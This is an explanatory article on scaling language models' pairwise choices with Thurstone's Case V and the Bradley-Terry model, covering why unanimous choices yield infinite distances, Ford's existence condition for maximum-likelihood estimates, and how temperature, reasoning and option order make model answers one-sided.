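# Scaling near-unanimous pairwise choices from language models: infinite z-scores in Thurstone's method and what can be done about them

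## How does Thurstone's method turn choices into a scale?

Thurstone's method of paired comparison is a statistical procedure that places items on a numerical scale using only choices between two items at a time. The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published it in 1927 to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime or the excellence of a piece of handwriting. Its simplest form, Case V, converts the proportion of times one item was chosen over another into a distance between them, which is longer when the majority is more lopsided.

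Researchers now apply the method, and close relatives of it, to language models. They show a model two texts or two possible events, ask it to pick one, repeat the question and scale the answers. Case V infers how close two items are from how inconsistently a judge chooses between them. But a language model often gives the same answer every time, and the formula returns an infinite distance for a unanimous result.

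### Why compare instead of rate?

Pairwise comparisons avoid two problems with scores out of ten, although scores are simpler to ask for. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, point out that two people may mean different things by a 3, and that a fixed range prevents someone from giving a 15. But comparisons give only relative information. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

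Language models have a further weakness with numbers, which is that their scores bunch. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had several models score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gave a 1 or an 8 to most of the campaign advertisements in one collection. Distances computed from scores like these would say more about favourite digits than about advertisements. So the researchers also showed the models two advertisements at a time, asked which was more negative towards the opposing candidate, and scaled the choices. The resulting scores were better measurements than the plain ratings. (Averaging the nine possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the model gave it, did better still.)

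The other main use is to measure what a model prefers, where "prefers" need only mean that its choices follow a pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then used the fitted positions to compute exchange rates, such as roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life in OpenAI's GPT-4o. These rates depend entirely on the spacing between items, so they could not be computed from a ranking alone, however reliable.

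### From a wavering judgment to a distance

The same weight may feel heavier the second time someone lifts it. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone built his theory on such fluctuations. Each time a judge meets an item, it evokes a value on an inner scale. Thurstone called this the discriminal process. Over many encounters, these values form a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. The curve's mean is the item's position on the scale, and its standard deviation measures how much impressions of the item vary.

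Now put two items before the judge. Each evokes a value, and the judge names the item whose value happens to be higher on that occasion. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the two means and σ₁ and σ₂ for the two standard deviations. If the fluctuations are independent, the difference between the two values also follows a normal curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Item 1 wins whenever that difference is above zero, so its chance of winning is the share of the curve that lies above zero:

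P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. Two items with equal means give Φ(0), which is 0.5. A gap of one standard deviation gives Φ(1), which is 0.84.

Inverting the formula lets us measure the gap between two items from the observed proportion. The z-score of that proportion is the point on the standard normal curve below which that share of the distribution lies. It equals the gap in units of the standard deviation of the difference between the two items.

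Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives a more general version in which the two fluctuations may be correlated. It can't be solved without further assumptions, because if every pair has its own correlation, each new observation adds a new unknown. Thurstone therefore distinguished five cases. The fifth makes the strongest assumptions, that the fluctuations are independent and that every item has the same standard deviation σ. The denominator is then σ√2 for all pairs, so the distance between any two items is their z-score times σ√2. Thurstone considered this case good enough for coarse scaling but warned against assuming it without an experimental test.

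The constant is a matter of convention. Tsukida and Gupta set the standard deviation of the difference to 1, so the distance equals the z-score. Thurstone set σ to 1, which makes every distance √2 (about 1.414) times as large. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits the equal-variance model to a language model's choices, also keeps the √2. The choice changes the unit of the scale but not the ratio of one distance to another.

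### The procedure of 1927

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone applied the idea to crime. He paired each of nineteen offences, including vagrancy, forgery and homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. For each pair, 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the more serious offence, and they had to guess if they could not decide.

Thurstone counted the underlinings and turned the counts into proportions. Of the students, 75.4 percent thought forgery worse than bootlegging, so one cell of his table held 0.754 and the cell for the reverse comparison held 0.246. A second table held the corresponding z-scores, about +0.69 and −0.69. He then added up each offence's column of z-scores. Dividing each sum by the number of offences gives an average, and the difference between two averages is the estimated distance between the two offences. Comparisons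 determine only the differences between values, so the zero point had to be chosen separately. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, the mildest offence, which made all the other values positive.

Because of the averaging, the relative positions of two offences depend on indirect comparisons as well as the direct one. In the direct comparison, 56 percent of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked highest on the scale because of how the two compared with the other seventeen offences. Thurstone acknowledged that this reversal might be noise. The statistician Frederick Mosteller later showed that the column averages are also the least-squares solution, meaning they minimize the total squared error between the differences in position and the z-scores in the table.

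A scale has far fewer positions than there are pairs, so it may not reproduce all the observed proportions. Thurstone checked this by converting distances back into proportions and comparing them with the students' choices. For seduction against forgery, with positions of 2.273 and 1.562, he predicted 83 percent and observed 82. That prediction used a separate estimate of each offence's fluctuation. Case V, which assumes equal fluctuations, would give only 76 percent for the same gap, a less accurate prediction. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) later tested Case V throughout. In that study, 239 students chose between 21 nationalities and races, and the calculated proportions differed from the observed ones by 0.03 on average. Thurstone had printed some pairs twice on the same form, and their proportions differed by 0.019 between the two appearances, so a good part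 of the misfit was ordinary unreliability in the answers.

The theory behind this procedure describes one judge who answers the same question many times and whose impressions fluctuate, but the 266 students answered only once each. The proportion therefore reflects disagreement between people, and the normal curve has to describe a spread of opinion. Thurstone called this "a weak point in the argument" but thought it acceptable as long as the group was not split into camps. His ideal case was a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times.

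Few people would answer the same question hundreds of times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. A language model can do so with none of the previous rounds in its context, so in principle it fits the law of comparative judgment better than Thurstone's students did.

### A worked example

Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, lie at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, in units of the standard deviation of the difference. Case V predicts that B beats A 69 percent of the time, as does C against B, because both gaps are 0.5. It predicts that C beats A, and D beats C, 84 percent of the time, and that D beats B 93 percent of the time and A 98 percent of the time.

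We can work out the positions from the proportions alone. Each cell below gives the z-score for the column item against the row item, with the proportion in brackets.

| Compared with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.84) | 2.00 (0.98) |
| B | −0.50 (0.31) | 0 | 0.50 (0.69) | 1.50 (0.93) |
| C | −1.00 (0.16) | −0.50 (0.31) | 0 | 1.00 (0.84) |
| D | −2.00 (0.02) | −1.50 (0.07) | −1.00 (0.16) | 0 |
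| Column average | −0.875 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Position with A at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Each column average equals the item's true position minus 0.875, the mean position of all four items. Adding 0.875 to each average puts A at zero and restores the original scale. Starting from proportions rounded to two decimals would give positions of 0, 0.52, 1.01 and 2.02, which are close enough for most purposes.

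The example also lets us test the model, because three distances must account for all six proportions. If B beats A 69 percent of the time and C beats B 69 percent of the time, then under the model C must beat A 84 percent of the time. Observing 70 or 97 percent over enough comparisons would count against the model.

### The logistic version, and maximum likelihood

Most recent work on language models replaces the normal curve with a very similar one, the logistic curve. The result is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Every item has a positive strength γ, and

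P(1 over 2) = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If u is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

which has the same form as Case V: the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. In place of the z-score stands the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). (Rasch's model of test answers leads to the same likelihood.)

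The choice of curve matters little in the middle of the range. Averaging the log-odds of the six proportions above by column, as before, gives positions of 0, 0.90, 1.76 and 3.58. The unit is different, but rescaling so that D is at 2 again puts B at 0.50 and C at 0.98. The logistic curve has fatter tails, though, so when the two curves have the same variance, it gives somewhat longer distances for proportions near 0 or 1, as Tsukida and Gupta point out.

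Averaging gives every z-score the same weight, although some are much less reliable than others. With 100 comparisons per pair, one more win for B over A (70 instead of 69) moves the z-score by 0.03, while one more win for D over A (99 instead of 98) moves it by 0.27. Thurstone recognized this problem and worked out weights to correct for it, but the calculations were too laborious to do by hand for a long list of items.

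Maximum likelihood takes care of the weighting without a separate correction. Instead of converting each proportion into a distance, one starts from a guess at all the positions and asks how probable the observed choices would be if the guess were right. For B against A, with 69 wins and 31 losses, the contribution is

69 × ln Φ(μB − μA) + 31 × ln Φ(μA − μB)

A computer adds up these terms for all six pairs and adjusts the positions to maximize the total. Tsukida and Gupta show that the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a peak lower than the highest one. With only two items, the answer is exactly Thurstone's z-score. With more, it generally differs from the column averages, because each pair is weighted by how much information its data provide.

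Cattelan gives an example with real choices, in which 186 of 303 Viennese students preferred London to Paris for a semester abroad, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Thurstone's model, fitted to all the pairs among six universities, puts London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, with Stockholm at zero. The gap between London and Paris implies that students choose London over Paris 66 percent of the time, which matches the raw figures if each undecided student counts as half a choice for each city.

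### Putting the question to a language model

In their standard query, Mazeika and colleagues tell the model that two options describe observations about the state of the world and ask which implied state it would prefer. They list the two events as Option A and Option B and instruct the model to reply with only "A" or "B". Like Thurstone's underlining, this is a forced choice that doesn't allow ties. They then swap the two events and ask again, giving the model each prompt ten times in most of their experiments. They combine the answers from both orders into one proportion.

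Swapping the order of the options guards against choices that depend on which one comes first. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Pooling the two orders in the $3,000 case gives a proportion of one half, which seems right for two offers of about equal value.

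Studies differ in which pairs they compare and which model they fit. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and pools repetitions and both orders in the same way. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses only 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, which have 124,750 possible pairs, and chooses new pairs based on earlier results. Mazeika and colleagues fit a related but less restrictive model than Case V, giving each event its own standard deviation instead of assuming they are all equal.

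Whether ten repetitions produce ten identical answers depends partly on a setting called temperature, written T. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a separate routine then selects the next token, often by a random draw. The token probability of "A" is the chance that the draw produces "A" at that point. Temperature affects the conversion, because the routine divides each score by T before exponentiating. According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the model's own probabilities are unchanged at T = 1 and become more even above 1, while the most probable token gets nearly all of the probability as T approaches 0.

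Suppose a model's score for "A" is 1 higher than its score for "B", and it can choose no other token. The model answers "A" 62 percent of the time at a temperature of 2, 73 percent at 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and always at 0. A researcher who scaled these answers would find a different distance at each temperature, even though the scores are the same.

There is evidence that a language model sometimes behaves more like Thurstone's pooled students than his single observer, even though its random draws all come from one model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive and the executive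 over an old woman, but strongly picked the old woman over the athlete. Three points on a line cannot produce such a cycle. Across nearly all models and tasks, the inconsistencies were larger than a single scale with random noise would allow, and fixing the wording and order did not remove them. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself, which is close to the split group that Thurstone worried about. The departures from a single scale can be small. For GPT-OSS 20B, with wording and order fixed, the proportion for the outer pair of a triple fell short of what the two inner pairs required, and the average shortfall exceeded the chance level by one to three percentage points, depending on the task. A single scale is therefore often a fair approximation, but a study should test it.

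Some researchers remove randomness on purpose. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences that uses the Bradley-Terry model, sets the temperature to 0 and presents the same pair of films ten times. A model passes this consistency check if its answers to a repeated pair agree, on average, at least 95 percent of the time. Consistency is a sensible requirement for a questionnaire, but it removes most of the variation in answers that Case V needs to tell a small distance from a large one.

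## Why does a unanimous choice produce an infinite score?

A pair is unanimous if one item won every comparison. The winner's choice proportion is then 1 and the loser's is 0, and Case V can't turn either number into a finite distance. A z-score for a proportion of 1 would need the whole area under the normal curve to lie to its left. But the curve never ends, so some of the area lies to the right of every finite point. The z-score for 1 is therefore +∞, and the z-score for 0 is −∞. Tsukida and Gupta call this the 0/1 problem.

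### The z-score near 1

The trouble starts well before a proportion reaches 1, as these values show.

| Proportion | z-score | Slope of the z-score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,500 | 9.21 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Each extra nine in the proportion adds a little less to the z-score than the last, but the z-score has no upper limit. It rises with the proportion at a rate of 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, so the rate grows as the curve gets lower. With 1,000 comparisons of a pair, one item's 501st win raises the z-score by 0.0025, its 999th raises it by 0.21, and its 1,000th makes it infinite.

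An infinite z-score stays infinite when the unit changes. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) uses a scale on which a 75 percent majority counts as a distance of 1, which multiplies every z-score by about 1.48 and so turns 2.33 into 3.45. The log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model are also infinite for a unanimous choice.

Thurstone's method then averages each column, so a single infinite z-score also affects the distances between other pairs. Suppose D beats A every time in the four-item example, while the other five proportions stay as they were. The cell for D against A becomes +∞, so the average of D's column is (∞ + 1.5 + 1 + 0) / 4, which is infinite. A's average is −∞ for the same reason. D is now infinitely far from B and C as well, even though the z-scores for those two pairs are still 1.5 and 1. Only the distance between B and C remains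 finite. If an item has both a unanimous win and a unanimous loss, its column contains +∞ and −∞, and their sum is undefined.

This can happen even when the judge is quite noisy. With 20 comparisons per pair and the original positions of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, about 74 percent of data sets would contain at least one unanimous pair, usually D against A.

### What a unanimous sample can establish

Under Case V, the true probability of a choice is Φ of a finite distance, so it is always less than 1. An observed proportion of 1 is therefore partly due to sampling chance, because the rarer answer was possible but didn't come up.

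Unanimous answers are common even when the judge's preference is not certain. If a judge prefers B to A with probability 0.9, ten independent answers will all favour B with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The figure is 11 percent for a true probability of 0.8 and 90 percent for 0.99. True probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to distances of 0.84, 1.28 and 2.33, so the same ten-out-of-ten result can come from any of these distances.

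A unanimous choice produces an infinite score when we choose the distance that makes the data most probable. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. If p is the first player's chance of winning a game, the likelihood is proportional to p⁵. This is 0.59 at p = 0.9, 0.95 at p = 0.99 and 0.995 at p = 0.999, and it reaches its maximum only at p = 1, which means an infinite gap in ability. Glickman accepts this estimate as a faithful summary of the likelihood but considers it a poor prediction, since the loser might well win the sixth game. The likelihood is also nearly flat close to p = 1, so five straight wins barely distinguish a distance of 2.33 (p = 0.99) from one of 3.09 (p = 0.999).

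A unanimous result is still evidence against short distances. Suppose that B beats A 20 times out of 20. If the true probability of B winning were 0.86, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, and it would be rarer at lower probabilities. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the probability is therefore about 0.86, and the lower bound on the distance is the z-score of 0.86, which is 1.08. There is no upper bound, because a longer distance only makes a unanimous result more likely.

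The next table gives the same bound for other sample sizes, assuming independent answers. Its last column shows the largest finite z-score a pair can produce by itself, which happens when the weaker item wins exactly once.

| Comparisons, all won by one item | Lower bound on its true probability | Minimum distance | Largest finite z-score with one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.28 |
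| 20 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 1.89 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 2.75 | 3.09 |

With 20 comparisons, the z-score jumps from 1.64 at 19 wins to infinity at 20, so two items that are really 2.5 apart can't get a z-score near 2.5 from their own comparisons. A unanimous result only sets a minimum distance between the items, and increasing the number of comparisons from 10 to 1,000 raises that minimum by only about two units.

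### When maximum likelihood fails

Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood as the best way to handle the 0/1 problem. This method never computes the z-score of an observed proportion, and they argue that the other terms in the log-likelihood keep the scores finite.

This is right for a single unanimous pair among noisy ones. If each pair of the four items at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 is compared 20 times, and the expected results are rounded to whole numbers, B beats A 14 times, C beats B 14 times, C beats A 17 times, D beats C 17 times, D beats B 19 times and D beats A all 20 times. The column averages for A and D are infinite, but maximum likelihood under Case V puts the items at 0, 0.55, 1.09 and 2.20 and predicts that D would beat A 98.6 percent of the time.

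The unanimous pair does so little harm here because its term in the log-likelihood, 20 × ln Φ(μD − μA), rises as D and A move apart but can never exceed zero. At the fitted distance the term is −0.28, so moving them further apart could add at most 0.28. Stretching the scale further would also make C's three wins over D less and less probable, and the penalty for that has no limit.

Without those upsets, nothing keeps the scores finite. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists and is unique if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In Glickman's informal version, every set of competitors must both beat and lose to someone outside it.

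Ford's condition can be pictured as a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten at least once. The condition holds if we can get from any item to any other by following arrows, a property called strong connectivity. Ford proved the result for the Bradley-Terry model, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) restates it in that form. The result also applies to Case V. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof for a wide class of noise curves that includes the normal one.

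To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a group of items has beaten the rest and never lost to them. If we raise all the group's scores by the same amount, the distances within the group and among the remaining items don't change, so the results there are exactly as probable as before. Every result between the two sides was a win for the raised group, so all of those become more probable. Raising the group further always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum.

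If the condition holds, the scores that maximize the likelihood are finite distances apart. Spreading the scores out without limit would make the gap between some pair of neighbours in the ranking grow without limit too. The condition guarantees that some item below that gap has beaten some item above it. As the gap grew, the model's probability of that win would fall towards zero, and the log-likelihood would fall towards minus infinity.

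A few small cases show what passes and what fails.

| Results | Finite estimate for all items? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A 19 times out of 20 | Yes | Both items have a win |
| B beats A 20 times out of 20 | No | A has no win |
| Four items, with only D against A unanimous | Yes | A has beaten B, B has beaten C, and C has beaten D |
| D beats A, B and C every time, and these three have mixed results | No | Nothing beats D, although A, B and C lie at finite distances from one another |
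| P and Q win one game each against the other, as do R and S; P beats R once | No | Neither R nor S has beaten P or Q |
| The same, but S also beats Q once | Yes | The arrows run from P to R to S to Q and back to P |

The first case with P, Q, R and S comes from *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000). Each of the four teams has a win and a loss, so checking for undefeated or winless items would not reveal the problem. But only one game was played between the pairs (P, Q) and (R, S), and P won it, so the fit puts both P and Q infinitely far above R and S. It also gives Q a 100 percent chance of beating S, a team it never played.

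The same problem occurs in real data. Butler and Whelan fitted the 1998 football season of the Western Athletic Conference, in which 16 American college teams played eight conference games each. By the end of the season, thirteen teams formed one strongly connected group with finite distances between them. New Mexico, Nevada-Las Vegas and Hawaii had not beaten any of the thirteen, so the fit placed them infinitely far below. In mid-October, the fit had also placed Brigham Young infinitely far below San Jose State. Within a week, Brigham Young beat San Jose State and joined it in the main group, which made the gap finite. A judge that always gives the same answer never produces the contrary result needed to make such a gap finite.

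Nobody can check Ford's condition before seeing the results. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that it is not enough for a chain of compared pairs to connect every item to every other, because a chain of wins must also lead from every item to every other. When every pair is compared, an earlier theorem cited in the paper guarantees finite estimates with high probability, but only if there are enough comparisons and the range between the highest and lowest scores is small. Scores are measured in units of the noise, so less noise means a larger range for the same items.

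Software may also hide the failure. Most programs adjust the scores step by step until the log-likelihood barely improves. If one item beats another 20 times out of 20, moving them from 4 to 5 units apart raises the log-likelihood by 0.0006, and moving them from 5 to 6 raises it by 0.000006. A program that moves in steps of one unit and ignores gains below 0.001 would report a distance of 4. With a threshold of 0.00001 it would report 5, so the reported distance depends on the threshold. Butler and Whelan note that when a program hits its limit on the number of steps, the usual reason is that some of the estimates don't exist. They advise finding the infinite gaps first, by tracing the arrows, and then fitting only the groups that are strongly connected.

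Statisticians call the same problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression. Separation is complete if the model can give every observed result a probability of 1, and quasi-complete if it can do so for only some. Licht and colleagues mention that researchers often use a penalised likelihood, which adds a term that keeps the scores finite.

### The example with less noise

If the four items stay where they are and the standard deviation of the noise falls to a fifth of its earlier value, the items lie at 0, 2.5, 5 and 10 in units of the new standard deviation. The gaps between neighbours are still in the ratio 1:1:2, so a good method should return the same scale as before in a different unit.

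B now beats A 99.4 percent of the time, and C beats B equally often. In the other four pairs, the stronger item loses less than once in three million comparisons. If we compare each pair 20 times, B has an 88 percent chance of beating A every time, and C has the same chance against B. All six pairs are therefore unanimous about 78 percent of the time. When that happens, A has no wins, D has no losses, and the best fit puts all four items infinitely far from one another.

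Almost all of the remaining 22 percent of data sets also produce infinite distances. Suppose that A wins one of its 20 comparisons with B and every other pair is unanimous. Maximum likelihood then estimates the distance between A and B as 1.64, when the true distance is 2.5, and every other distance as infinite. A finite scale for all four items requires an upset at each step of the ranking, including a win for C over D, which would happen in fewer than one data set in ten million. With the original amount of noise and the same 20 comparisons per pair, it would happen in about 99.5 percent of data sets.

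A more consistent judge has therefore made the scale harder to recover. The order of the items is now almost certain, but the choices give almost no evidence about their spacing. Each unanimous pair gives the same minimum distance of 1.08, whether the true distance is 2.5, as for A and B, or 10, as for A and D. Adding the minimum distances between neighbours puts D at least 3.25 above A, though with somewhat less confidence, since three bounds must hold at once. But this sum depends only on the number of steps between A and D. Items at 0, 10, 20 and 30 would give the same six unanimous pairs and the same sum.

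### A unanimous cycle

Meeting Ford's condition isn't always reassuring. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 20 times out of 20. Thurstone's averages are undefined because every column contains both +∞ and −∞. But a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists, because the arrows form a circle that leads from any item to any other.

When A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the fitted model gives all three items the same score. It therefore predicts a 50 percent win rate for each pair, although the observed rate is 100 percent. Raising A above B would make A's wins over B more probable, but no set of scores can also put B above C and C above A. Any change that improves the fit for two of the pairs worsens it by more for the third.

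*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) makes this point about Elo ratings, which are used in chess and based on the same logistic formula. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so their ratings can't be used to predict that paper beats rock. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted win rates have the same sum as the observed ones, so very different tables of results can lead to identical ratings.

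A pure tie at least looks suspicious, but a mix of ties and gaps can look reasonable even when it misrepresents the choices. If we take the unanimous ranking of D over C over B over A and reverse one pair, so that A beats D 20 times out of 20, the choices form a cycle through all four items and every infinite distance disappears. The Bradley-Terry model then gives D and C the same score, although D won all 20 of their comparisons. It places B and A together 1.10 log-odds lower, which gives D a 75 percent chance of beating A, even though D lost to A every time.

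These distances are finite only because the results conflict. When choices don't fit a single ordering, maximum likelihood still returns the scores that come closest to fitting them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes this as a systematic pull towards the best approximation without cycles. Chawla and colleagues found cycles in language models' choices, so sensible-looking scores do not establish that a scale exists. Thurstone's check, which compares fitted proportions with observed ones, still works here. In the four-item case, it would show that the model predicts D beating A 75 percent of the time, although D never beats A in the data.

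## How often are language models' choices unanimous, and what do repeated answers add?

Some current models almost always give nearly all the probability to one answer, while others often divide it between the two answers to the same questions. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, measured this with European political parties. They gave each model the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing in a given year, a task they took from Di Leo and colleagues. They used one set of parties for each of nine European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019 and paired every party with every other in its set, for a total of 347,801 pairs. Each model judged each pair once, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

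GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI, gave the first party a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74 percent of the pairs. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, did so in 16 percent, and JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe, did so in 18 percent. JEV returns a probability for each answer on a list supplied by the user and does not write text.

From these figures, we can calculate that if we drew ten answers per pair at a temperature of 1, at least two-thirds of Luna's pairs would be unanimous on average. Ten draws at a probability of 0.99 all agree 90 percent of the time, so this minimum holds even if every pair outside the extreme 74 percent were divided. For Qwen, the minimum is about 14 percent.

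A model can be just as one-sided when it has hundreds of options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to pick one of 300 American airports as the destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it picked Chicago O'Hare every time. At 1.0, it picked O'Hare 97 percent of the time and Chicago Midway the rest of the time. When the researchers instead asked the model to write down a probability for each airport, a single reply covered about 35 airports, compared with at most two from the 300 repeated choices.

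*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* shows how much models differ in this respect.

This 2026 study had models answer two survey questions in the role of particular respondents, ten times per respondent at a temperature of 0.2. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all answers agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

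### Sending the same request twice

Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested whether a model makes the same choice when asked again. They asked which of two survey answers about how interest rates are determined showed more knowledge. When they sent 493 of these requests to JEV a second time, unchanged, it picked the same winner in all but seven cases (98.6 percent). The probabilities changed by 0.012 on average.

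JEV gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.70 in 31 percent of the survey pairs it judged without declaring a tie. It returns whichever answer is most probable, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 wins as reliably as one with 0.99, unless a small shift between runs puts another answer ahead. Recording only the winners therefore makes JEV look nearly unanimous and loses the difference between these probabilities.

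The same happens with an ordinary language model at a temperature of 0. Luna ran at that setting, and when Denney and DiGiuseppe sent it identical requests twice, its answers matched between 95.3 and 97.1 percent of the time. Since a model at temperature 0 should always give its highest-scoring answer, the changes presumably come from small differences in the computed scores between runs. Case V would have to estimate all its distances from these few changes.

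### Why the answers are so one-sided

Some pairs are easy. Any informed judge would always place a neo-fascist party to the right of a communist one. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models made forced choices between human values, answering five versions of each question. The five answers agreed most often when the two values were far apart in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as hedonism and universalism, and least often when they were neighbours, such as security and universalism.

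But easy pairs can't explain the gap between Luna and Qwen, because both judged the same parties. Better knowledge doesn't explain it either. Luna's scale agreed more closely with expert placements than Qwen's (average correlations of 0.84 and 0.76), but JEV's reached 0.88 with a quarter as many extreme probabilities as Luna's.

Another possible cause is post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities predicted its accuracy less well after post-training, and Luna fits that pattern. The evidence is indirect because they had no version of Luna from before post-training to test. Qwen3.8-27B also works as a chat assistant, so post-training need not make a model this one-sided.

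Model size may also affect how often choices are unanimous. Among the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more decisive and more consistent across versions of the same comparison. If that trend continues, infinite scores will become a bigger problem as models improve.

Temperature strongly affects any study that counts answers. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, ten answers will all agree about 3 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of "A" rises to 0.986, and ten answers will all agree 87 percent of the time. But temperature is not the only influence on how one-sided the results are. Llama picked O'Hare 97 percent of the time even at 1.0, and Qwen reported many middling probabilities although Denney and DiGiuseppe ran it at 0, like Luna.

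Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may leave little doubt about the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 200 mathematical problems with models that read images as well as text. Each model answered, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier reasoning still in view. The first answers were somewhat uncertain, but after one more round their probability was close to 1. Any remaining uncertainty would appear only if separate chains reached different answers, so a researcher has to rerun the whole chain to find it.

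Even agreement between separate chains can mislead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning makes repeated samples more likely to share a mistake. Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

Finally, repeating one prompt can miss variation that a different prompt would reveal. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* tested eight models at a temperature of 0, so repeating any one version of a question should have produced the same choice almost every time. Yet when the story around a dilemma changed across five versions, a model made the same choice in all five in only 57 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model.

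### When the order of the options decides

A model that answers "A" regardless of the options is unanimous in each order, but pooling the two orders gives a proportion of 0.5, so Case V puts both items at the same point. A model that chose at random would also end up near 0.5, but its answers would vary within each order. If answers never vary within an order, pooling can produce only proportions of 0, 0.5 or 1.

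Estimates of how often order matters differ. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites an audit in which GPT-4o-mini made 20.3 million comparisons between places, and 97 percent of its choices were consistent across the two orders. For JEV, swapping two survey answers about interest rates changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs, six times as often as repeating the request unchanged. Almost all of these reversals were in close pairs. Swapping changed the winner 37 percent of the time when JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5 (possible because it could also declare a tie). It changed none of the 12,103 winners with a probability above 0.95.

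Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models express indifference through order effects when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. For example, when GPT-4o chose between money and a car, it answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 but had a consistent preference at $1,000 and $10,000. Averaging over the two orders also made their model of preferences markedly better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of language models. They take this as strong evidence that "always A" means a 50–50 preference.

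Both results are also what we would expect from plain bias towards one position. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe such a bias by adding one term, b, to the Bradley-Terry model. If u₁ and u₂ are the scores of two items, then

log-odds of choosing item 1 when it comes first = u₁ − u₂ + b

log-odds of choosing item 1 when it comes second = u₁ − u₂ − b

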